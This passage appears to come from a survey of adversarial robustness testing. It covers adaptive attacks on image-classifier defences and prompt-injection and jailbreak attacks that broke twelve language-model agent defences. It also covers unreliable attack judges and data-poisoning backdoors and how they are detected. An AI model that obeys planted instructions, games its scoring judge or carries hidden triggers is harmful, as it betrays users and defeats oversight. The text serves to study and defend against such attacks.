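Adversarial training also has drawbacks. Madry and colleagues' classifier was 87.14% accurate on clean images, compared with about 95% for a good ordinary classifier of the time. Training against one kind of perturbation gives only limited protection against others. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the defences that withstand adaptive attacks, but adds that it scales poorly to larger models.

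### What a credible test needs

To test a defence, the attacker must know how it works. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that is built after the defence is fully specified and is limited only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, the tester has to attack the new version. Otherwise the designers may only have fitted the defence to one attack, much as a model can overfit to test data that its developers keep consulting.

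Knowing the defence helps an attacker only if the attack's objective, the quantity it tries to raise or lower, takes the defence into account. Carlini and Wagner tested a detector that runs the network many times, switching off random neurons each time, and rejects an image if the outputs disagree too much. They first combined the classifier and the detector into a single objective, which had worked against other detectors. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples, and a tester who stopped there would have thought it fairly strong. The attack struggled because the disagreement score varied too widely for the search to balance it against the size of the perturbation. They then used an objective that pushed many copies of the network, each with random neurons switched off, towards the same wrong label, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The detector did make attacks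 harder, since the perturbations on colour photographs had to be five times larger, but they were still invisible.

Tramèr and colleagues met a similar problem with a detector that adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the scores shift too much. Existing attacks tended to produce images that the classifier mislabelled either narrowly or with unusual confidence, and the detector could recognise both kinds by adding noise. The new attack instead altered each image until its scores matched those of a genuine image from another class. The designers had reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks. With one noise source, it caught 17% of the new ones, and after a further adjustment for the randomness it caught none.

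The attack also needs enough computation. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps when the image changes very slightly. Its designers attacked it with 20 to 40 steps and no repeats. Tramèr and colleagues took 100 steps and averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step, which smoothed out the jumps. Athalye and colleagues argue that a threat model should not put an artificial cap on computation, because a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

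The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. When Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps, it often stopped improving early and ended with a worse result than a better-designed search. A tester should therefore vary the method as well as the number of steps.

Finally, the tester should check that the attack itself works. Athalye and colleagues list several results that suggest a broken attack:

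- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has more information.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- Raising the perturbation limit does not raise the attack success rate.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the perturbation.

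The designers of the error-correcting codes missed a sign that their attack was too weak. They reported almost 40% accuracy with an ε of 0.5, on pixel values from 0 to 1. At that limit an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which is right about 10% of the time with ten classes. The designers saw accuracy fall as the limit rose and took this as evidence that they were not masking the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues traced the attack's weakness to a chain of logarithms and exponentials in the implementation that made the gradient numerically unstable. They removed the unnecessary steps and changed the attack's objective, which brought accuracy at the normal limit below 20%. Repeated attempts aimed at each wrong label brought it below 5%.

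These checks can show that an attack is too weak, but an attack that passes them may still be inadequate. The original evaluation of the noise-based detector showed no clear warning signs, but the detector still failed completely.

### Standard attack suites

Fitting an attack to each defence takes expertise and time, so researchers have tried to build standard tests that work reasonably well without either. The best known is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed so that users have no settings to tune. It combines four attacks and counts an image as safe only if all four fail.

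Two of the four are improved versions of PGD. They begin with large steps, halve the step size when progress stalls, and restart from the best point found so far. One uses the usual cost and the other uses a cost designed to resist gradient masking. In its basic form, the second cost is

−(z_y − largest other score) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the score for the correct label, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged, so large scores cannot flatten it. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's output scores, so a missing gradient does not affect it.

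Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers that do not use randomness. Accuracy under the attack was lower than originally reported for all but one, and lower by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For the one exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and that classifier's designers had restarted their own attack 180 times.

For one of the 49, a classifier of handwritten digits, a verifier had proved that no allowed change could cause at least 93.32% of the images to be misclassified. AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified. The true robust accuracy must lie between those figures, so AutoAttack overestimated it by at most 0.64 percentage points. Without such a proof, a tester can only judge an attack by comparing it with other attacks.

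AutoAttack exposed most of the weakness in the k-winners-take-all defence, but an adaptive attack exposed more. The defence's designers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, the smallest-perturbation attack found no adversarial examples, while the random search cut accuracy to 20.44%, and all four together cut it to 18.50%. Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack cut accuracy to 0.16% on a version of the same defence with nearly the same perturbation limit.

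Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a conclusive one. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it that way. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard then covered more than 120 models and listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its best known accuracy.

The strength of a standard attack also depends on its implementation. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, describe AttackBench, which tests the attacks themselves. They ran 102 attacks on nine networks and gave each attack the same number of queries. For each network, AttackBench takes the best result that any attack achieved at each perturbation size, then scores every attack by how close it comes to these best results. A score of 100% means that no other attack in the benchmark did better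 at any size, though the true worst case may be worse still.

The improved PGD from AutoAttack was among the best attacks, but on CIFAR-10 it scored 90.9% with one public library's code and only 26% with another's. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to small details, including the number of restarts and the choice of cost function. Two testers could therefore report using the same attack and reach very different conclusions about the same model.

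AttackBench shows that libraries can contain weak versions of attacks. This undercuts a claim that Goodfellow and Papernot made in June 2017 about CleverHans, a library of standard attacks and defences. They wrote that when a model stays accurate under one of the library's attacks, this "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". They were responding to a real problem, since a defence might look strong only because the researcher had written a weak version of the attack. A shared library does make results easier to compare, and it spares researchers from rewriting each attack.

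The claim would be wrong even if the library's code were perfect. Running the library is a static attack test, which a defence can pass by defeating only the attacks it includes. Goodfellow and Papernot noted in the same article that a model can resist the fast gradient sign method and fall to an attack that uses more computation. The k-winners-take-all result shows that a much better set of attacks had the same limitation three years later. A standard library can conclusively show that a defence is weak, but to support a claim that it is strong, someone also has to study how the defence works and try to defeat it.

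### Whether AI agents can replace the expert

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which is mainly about twelve defences for language models, observes that simple algorithms that need little compute break image defences far better than any person could. These statements are compatible because they concern different parts of the job. The algorithm searches for the perturbation, and the expert reads the defence, works out why the search is failing and changes the objective. An AI agent that can read and write code might be able to do the expert's part as well.

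AutoAdvExBench tests language-model agents by giving them the code of published defences and asking them to produce adversarial images. To find the defences, Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 papers from the previous ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and a language model picked out 1,652 that might propose defences. From these, they selected by hand 211 papers that had public code and differed enough from one another. They could not get most of the implementations to run, even after a few hours' work on each, and ended up with 51 working implementations of defences from 46 papers.

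Another 24 implementations came from a Google self-study course on evaluating robustness. These were also based on published defences, but the course's creators rewrote them to be as simple and easy to analyse as possible. Comparing the two sets shows how much an agent's success depends on tidy code.

For each defence, the agent received 1,000 images and a perturbation limit. It succeeded if it reduced the model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the researchers built an agent that worked in stages. It first had to get the defence running, then obtain a gradient, then try a single-step attack and finally a multi-step one.

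| Model | Teaching code: share broken | Real research code: share broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |

The agents often failed before they reached the part that needs an expert's insight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 real defences running in the required form. It obtained a gradient for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13 and completed a multi-step attack on 11. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the machine learning library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. The low scores therefore partly reflect trouble with old and messy software. But some failures involved gradient masking, where the agent followed a gradient that did not lead to a successful attack and could not find a way to correct it. Human experts had solved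 this problem for the ICLR defences.

The success measure is also rough because it does not compare the result with what the designers claimed, so a defence that accurately claimed 16% would count as broken. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have run some defences with poor settings, so breaking one in the benchmark does not prove that the original fails. Some of the defences already had published attacks that the models might have seen in training, although giving an agent the attack paper did not improve its results much.

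Scores had risen by July 2025, when Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues published the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the teaching implementations and 30% of the real ones, and the strongest combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so current ones would probably score higher. *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents, starting from a library of existing attack algorithms for language models, had devised new ones that outperformed them all.

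## Testing language models and agents by attack

Testers who alter an image only slightly know that its correct label hasn't changed. A language model, by contrast, reads and writes text of any length, and an attacker can usually send it anything. No measure of distance between two texts reliably shows how much their meanings differ, so testers of language models have no equivalent of ε. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) describe how this makes testing harder in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*.

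Attacks on language models are hard to find because text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a token cannot change slightly as a pixel can. An attacker with white-box access can use the gradient to guess which replacement tokens might help, but must then test them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a passage of only 20 tokens can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms. A well-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to choose one such passage. In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues noted that automated attacks often failed even on undefended models, and that skilled people did better.

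This weakness also removes a useful check for broken attacks. If an attack on an image classifier fails even with no limit on the perturbation, the attack must be broken. Attacks on text had no such limit and still often failed.

Deciding whether an attack has succeeded is also harder. A model may agree to help with a harmful request and then give wrong or useless information, and people disagree about how to count such answers. Developers also want different things from their models. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although not every developer trains its models to avoid it.

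An attack's success can be easier to check when the model is an agent, meaning that it can call tools, for example to send an email or query a database. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent simulated office and travel tasks and plants an attacker's instructions in the material that the agent's tools return. The tester can check whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. This kind of prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that the user is the victim rather than the attacker.

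### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The broadest retest of language-model defences is *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Milad Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. They argued that researchers had forgotten what they learned from image classifiers. Most designers had used static attack tests that replayed known prompts, or had run general-purpose search algorithms with little computation. The team attacked twelve defences of four kinds:

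- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate models that try to detect attacks.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a hidden check. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from planted instructions.

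The threat models covered three levels of access: white-box access, black-box access with the model's scores for possible outputs, and black-box access to the finished text alone.

All the attacks followed the same loop of proposing an input, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. The first kind used gradients, through GCG. The second used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model by trial and error. The model made five attempts per session, receiving the target's response and a score after each, and the training algorithm updated it after groups of sessions. The third was an evolutionary search of up to 800 queries, in which one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another rated them from 1 to 10. The fourth was a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand and watched how the agent responded.

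The table gives results for the evolutionary search on AgentDojo. Every row uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro except the one for Meta-SecAlign, a retrained version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate, static | Attack success rate, adaptive | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
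| Meta-SecAlign | 73% | 5% (designers reported 2%) | 96% | 37 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard was the most resistant detector, but it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. The median number of queries excludes searches that never succeeded.

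The static test could badly underestimate a model's vulnerability even when the model had no defence. GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, was the hardest target overall. Without a defence, static attacks never succeeded against it, but the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. With Spotlighting, the search's success rate fell to 47%. The team expected running several searches in parallel to raise both rates.

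The other four defences did no better on their own benchmarks. Reinforcement learning beat StruQ in every case tried, and its attack success rate was 100% against Circuit Breakers and 98% against RPO. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

Knowing the defence helped attackers, as it had with image classifiers. Against MELON on the Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence. With full details, it found instructions that took effect only in the first of MELON's two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

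The twelve defences, like the thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested, are not a representative sample. The team also left out systems that set the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. These systems are a type of defence outside the model, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that designers had mostly tested them on fixed attacks.

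The team concluded that surviving attacks of this kind is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and warned designers not to treat its attacks as a target. Adjusting a defence until it stops these particular attacks turns an adaptive test into a static one.

### People against automated attackers

The team could compare the evolutionary search with the contest on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while the contestants succeeded on all 29, often with fewer queries.

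The comparison favours people because it counts a success if any participant in the contest succeeded, while the search ran only once on each combination. Only three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A large and varied group of people therefore found attacks that one automated run missed, but the result does not show that a typical person is a stronger attacker than the search.

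Automated attackers improved quickly over the following year. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack the company's other models. The model learned by playing against models trained to resist it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT‑Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers.

By autumn 2026, attacks written by people looked much less effective against the newest models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from the Gray Swan Arena, a large public contest, succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The attacks were transferred from the contest, so the figure is only weak evidence of what the same people could do if they worked on the new models directly.

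Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built a stronger automated attacker, made up of teams of AI agents that search in parallel, share notes and can see the best attempts so far. In each of 100 scenarios, the planted text contained an instruction to take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user wanted to book a tutoring session and the planted instruction was to record some health readings. The researchers chose harmless actions because a model may refuse a harmful one simply by recognising the harm, even if it would follow other planted instructions.

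The agents reliably found successful attacks, including on models that had looked robust on public benchmarks. The researchers had switched off Gemini's protections outside the model, so the results concern the models alone. Every target was less resistant to more capable attackers. A measured attack success rate can therefore go out of date as attackers improve, even if the system stays the same.

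### One attempt or the best of many

Two testers can report very different attack success rates for the same system without either making a mistake. For language models, the rate is usually the share of the attacker's goals that the attack achieved, such as the share of harmful requests the model answered. It depends on how many attempts the tester makes at each goal, because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

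Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests. System A always refuses 40 of them and has a 2% chance of answering each of the other 60 on any attempt. System B always refuses 98 and has a 60% chance of answering each of the other two. If a system has probability p of answering a request on one attempt, the chance that it answers at least once in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

| Expected attack success rate | System A | System B |
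|---|---|---|
| One attempt per request | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Best of 100 attempts per request | 52% | 2% |

The systems look identical with one attempt per request, but very different with 100. Both figures are correct, but they describe what happens when someone asks once and when someone keeps trying. Comparing one system's single-attempt figure with another's 100-attempt figure is therefore a mistake.

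Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison that gave one attack many more attempts than the other. Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak method, had a reported attack success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation generated 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising, while GCG generated only one. With 392 attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success.

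Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition alone can achieve. They sent 160 plain requests to another Llama 2 model, with no jailbreak and with the settings adjusted to make its answers more varied. Over 50 attempts per request, the attack success rate was 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, and many had scored below 60%. The two experiments used different methods to judge success, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who reports the best of many attempts for a new attack should show that it beats repeating the plain request.

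The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* shows how the choice of measure can change the verdict on a defence. For one task and one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the MELON defence and 0.4% succeeded with it. MELON looks very effective by this success rate, which gives some indication of the effort an attacker needs. But it failed the test of whether it could be beaten at all, because at least one attack got through.

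### Prompt sets and judges

An attack success rate also depends on which requests the tester tries. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused were supposed to break AI companies' rules, and models answered between 31% and 52% of them on the first attempt. But some of the requests seem harmless. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The test counted answers to the acceptable requests as failures, even though a model that gave them was behaving properly.

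Someone or something must then decide which answers count as successes. Because reading thousands of answers is expensive, researchers usually leave this to an automated judge, either a classifier trained for the purpose or a general chat model. If α is the true attack success rate, the rate that a judge reports on average is

reported rate = (share of real successes it catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

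Suppose the true attack success rate, α, is 50% for two systems. On the first system's answers, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. The second system writes in a different style, and the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, which gives 60%. The judge is right about 80% of the answers in both cases, yet the second system looks less safe. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and each attack.

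Depending on which judge labels the answers, a tester could conclude that the same attack nearly always worked or that it hardly ever did. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared several judges with human verdicts on 596 answers. A trained classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of those it flagged were harmless. Three chat models raised fewer false alarms in most cases, but caught only between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers.

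False alarms matter more when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 attempts is 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which gathered 6,642 human labels for answers from four models under five kinds of attack, found this effect in practice. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

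When the researchers balanced the sample between harmful and harmless answers, the four judges they tested were right only slightly more often than a coin toss. Combining the judges did not solve the problem, because all four sometimes gave the same wrong verdict. The sample was harder than usual, though, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify.

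An attack that uses a judge's score to guide its search may learn to fool the judge instead of the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes a reinforcement learning attack that raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, without achieving anything useful. For this reason, all the successful attacks in the paper were checked by hand.

Agent tests can also give wrong results, even though they record what the agent did. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) examined a prompt injection benchmark that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted. The user's own task often required the same tool, so an agent that ignored the attacker could still count as compromised. Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by checking what the agent had asked the tool to do, and the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

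The same benchmark had failed to deliver 39 of its 43 planted instructions but had counted those runs as attacks. The reported attack success rate against one open model had been 62.8%, but in Shaw's corrected version the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed it. This result removes the evidence that the model was very vulnerable, but it does not show that the model is robust, because the attacks were static.

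### Two defences broken and rebuilt

A successful attack can show designers what to fix. Meta-SecAlign, one of the twelve defences, trains a model on pairs of answers, one that follows the user and one that follows the planted instructions. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) identified a weakness in this approach in *SecOPD*. A model under attack often does both the user's task and the planted one in a single answer, and training that rates the whole answer gives the model no signal about which part was wrong.

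Their replacement, SecOPD, rates each token separately. During training, the model answers a request whose accompanying text contains planted instructions. A frozen copy of the original model receives the same request without those instructions and scores each token of the answer by how likely it would have been to write it. Tokens that respond to the planted instructions score lower than those that belong to the user's task, and training makes the low-scoring tokens less likely.

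Peng and colleagues applied both defences to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. Their strongest test was PISmith, an adaptive attack that trains a new attacking model for each target. They gave PISmith ten attempts at each of 1,024 examples.

| Defence | Static attacks | Simple adaptive attack | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

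A tester who used only the simple adaptive attack would have thought Meta-SecAlign fairly strong. That attack was adaptive but not powerful, because it only imitated the markers that separate parts of the model's input. Peng and colleagues also tried another training method that rates whole answers, and PISmith still succeeded 61.2% of the time. This supports their explanation that rating each token made the difference.

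SecOPD kept the model's average score on seven tests of ordinary ability at 88.1%, the same as without a defence. But on AgentDojo, where Peng and colleagues used only static attacks, it was only slightly better than Meta-SecAlign. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time against SecOPD and 5.5% against Meta-SecAlign. Peng and colleagues don't claim to have solved prompt injection, and they expect that stronger attacks may break their model. The 9.0% also comes from their own test, and when outsiders tested image defences, they usually got worse results than the designers had.

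Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, attacked a jailbreak detector called JBShield. It checks inside a model for one signal that a prompt is harmful and another that it is a jailbreak, and blocks the prompt only if both are strong. Its designers had reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings. Derya and Sunar's attack kept the first signal weak and succeeded up to 53.4% of the time. They also built a new detector that looks for unusual patterns across several layers of the network. An adaptive attack with full knowledge of this detector succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation.

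### How much effort to allow the attacker

If an attack costs 13 times as much, some attackers will give up. One objection to tests with unlimited attackers is therefore that nobody faces such attackers in practice. Schwinn and colleagues argue that an attacker with no constraints can usually get past any defence, so these tests work better as sanity checks than as realistic threat models. Schwinn and colleagues would include the cost of attacking in the threat model. Real attackers may also learn less from each attempt than testers do. Participants in the contest could watch the agent respond, but someone who plants instructions on a web page may never find out what an agent did with them. A company can also block an account after hundreds of suspicious requests.

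*The Attacker Moves Second* replies that it set out to test whether each defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. If a tester stops after ten queries, a low attack success rate may reflect that limit more than the strength of the defence. Cryptography depends on attackers having limited computation, but breaking a good cipher would take more than anyone has. A defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day has no comparable protection.

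The reply is convincing when designers claim that a defence is secure. The attacks on these defences also did not need many resources. In the evolutionary search, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across all combinations of model and defence. An attacker who gets no feedback from the victim's agent may also be able to practise on another copy of the same product.

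The objection has more force when designers claim only that a defence makes attacks harder. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. To support that weaker claim, a tester should report the attack success rate at several budgets, much as Biggio and colleagues plotted detection rates against the number of changes to a PDF. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies by Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), recommends choosing those budgets before the test, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards. A modest budget would have revealed the problem for most of the defences in the evolutionary search, which usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries.

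## Attacks as tests of training data and privacy

The attacks described so far work on a finished model's inputs. Attackers can also tamper with a model through its training data, because developers of language models collect much of that data from the public web, where anyone can post. An attacker can also use a finished model to learn whose records it was trained on. Testers imitate both kinds of attacker.

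### Planting poisoned data

To test for a backdoor, a tester must first create one by picking a trigger and a behaviour, writing training examples that pair the two, and training a model on a mixture of these examples and ordinary data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports three measurements of such models. Attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger on which the model misbehaves. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which it behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts with a phrase similar to the trigger. A model with a well-made backdoor scores high on all three, so a held-out test will not reveal the backdoor.

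A high attack success rate proves that the tested training method can learn the backdoor from the amount of poisoned data used, while a low rate shows only that one way of poisoning the data failed. A developer can't use either result to determine whether someone else has already poisoned the model.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. This would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more data. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, and some of the smaller ones on half or double that. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the researchers trained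 every combination three times.

The researchers designed the backdoor to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. They measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, which were trained on over 20 times more clean data.

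The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the further training on a smaller set of examples that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success rate. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share, also determines whether agents that use tools learn a backdoor.

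The figure of 250 comes from tests of simple backdoors in pretrained models that had not been through the safety training developers apply before release, so it is not a general threshold. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. But the study does undermine percentages as a safety margin, because a developer who knows that less than 0.001% of a training set is poisoned can't conclude that the poison is harmless.

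### When clean data strengthens the poison

A developer might check a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone and looking for bad behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that a batch can pass this test and still create a backdoor once the developer mixes it with clean data.

In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and write 5,000 lists of numbers for requests that mentioned a particular first name. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists. Models can pick up a trait from another copy of themselves through unrelated data like this, but this copy never answered in German. Next, the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. The resulting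 model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned the name, and never otherwise.

Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training does not explain the result. With the total held at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and was zero when all were poisoned.

| Poisoned data | Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poison alone | Poison with clean data |
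|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking copy | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete names of birds | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Examples of gaming a marking scheme | Gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled handwritten digits | Labels other digits "7" | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B and the last is for a small image classifier. In the third experiment, 4.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers were misaligned before any fine-tuning.

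Clarke and colleagues think the cause is an ambiguity in the poisoned data. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so training can link German to either. It tends to link German to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the same task without any link to German, which leaves only the name. They express this in a simple regression model:

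L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, and n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value of q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that match the poison exactly. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. When a is 50 and c is 1,500, L is 3% with 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 matching clean examples are added. Clarke and colleagues chose those constants for illustration, so the close match with the experiment is not evidence for the model. The model's prediction that unrelated clean data will not raise L is a better test. When they replaced the clean lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared.

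These results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, who always mixed their poison with clean data. The results are also limited to small models and to poison that the researchers built themselves, and a second model learned German without any clean data when it was given enough poisoned lists. Still, a tester has to check a batch of data inside the mixture that the developer will use, and changing the mixture may invalidate the result.

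### Looking for a backdoor without the trigger

Unlike the tester who planted a backdoor, an auditor who receives a finished model has to find the trigger, and may not know what behaviour to look for. There are too many possible phrases to try them all, and the model's answers give little guidance, because a backdoor with high near-trigger accuracy usually stays inactive even when the auditor tries a phrase close to the trigger. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which participants searched several language models for planted phrases that would unlock harmful answers to any request.

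White-box access gives the auditor more information. In February 2026 Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research towards a practical scanner for models with public weights. The scanner does not need to know the trigger or the backdoor's behaviour, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). It detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models with backdoors that make them write insecure code, where the output varies more.

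A detection that comes with a working trigger is conclusive, because anyone can test the trigger. A clean scan is much weaker evidence, because the scanner missed five models. The sample also included only 13 clean models, and a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

Other methods give clues to a backdoor but don't prove it exists. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found a group of phrases resembling the trigger of a backdoored Llama 2 model, but none of them activated the backdoor. Some backdoors may be impossible to find in practice, since theorists have constructed ones that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect.

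### Certificates from partitioned training

A developer can train a model in a way that provably limits the effect of poisoned data, without searching for the poison. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into k parts, train a separate classifier on each part, and let the classifiers vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding or removing one example changes only one part and at most one vote.

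An attacker who switches one vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. Apart from a small adjustment for ties, the certificate for a given input is therefore

changes tolerated = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

Suppose 34 of 50 classifiers label a road sign "stop" and 13 label it "yield". The gap is 21 votes, so no set of 10 additions or removals can change the result, even if every classifier trained on an affected part of the data switches from "stop" to "yield". Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. The proof doesn't require the developer to start with clean data.

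| Training images | Parts | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated by at least half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
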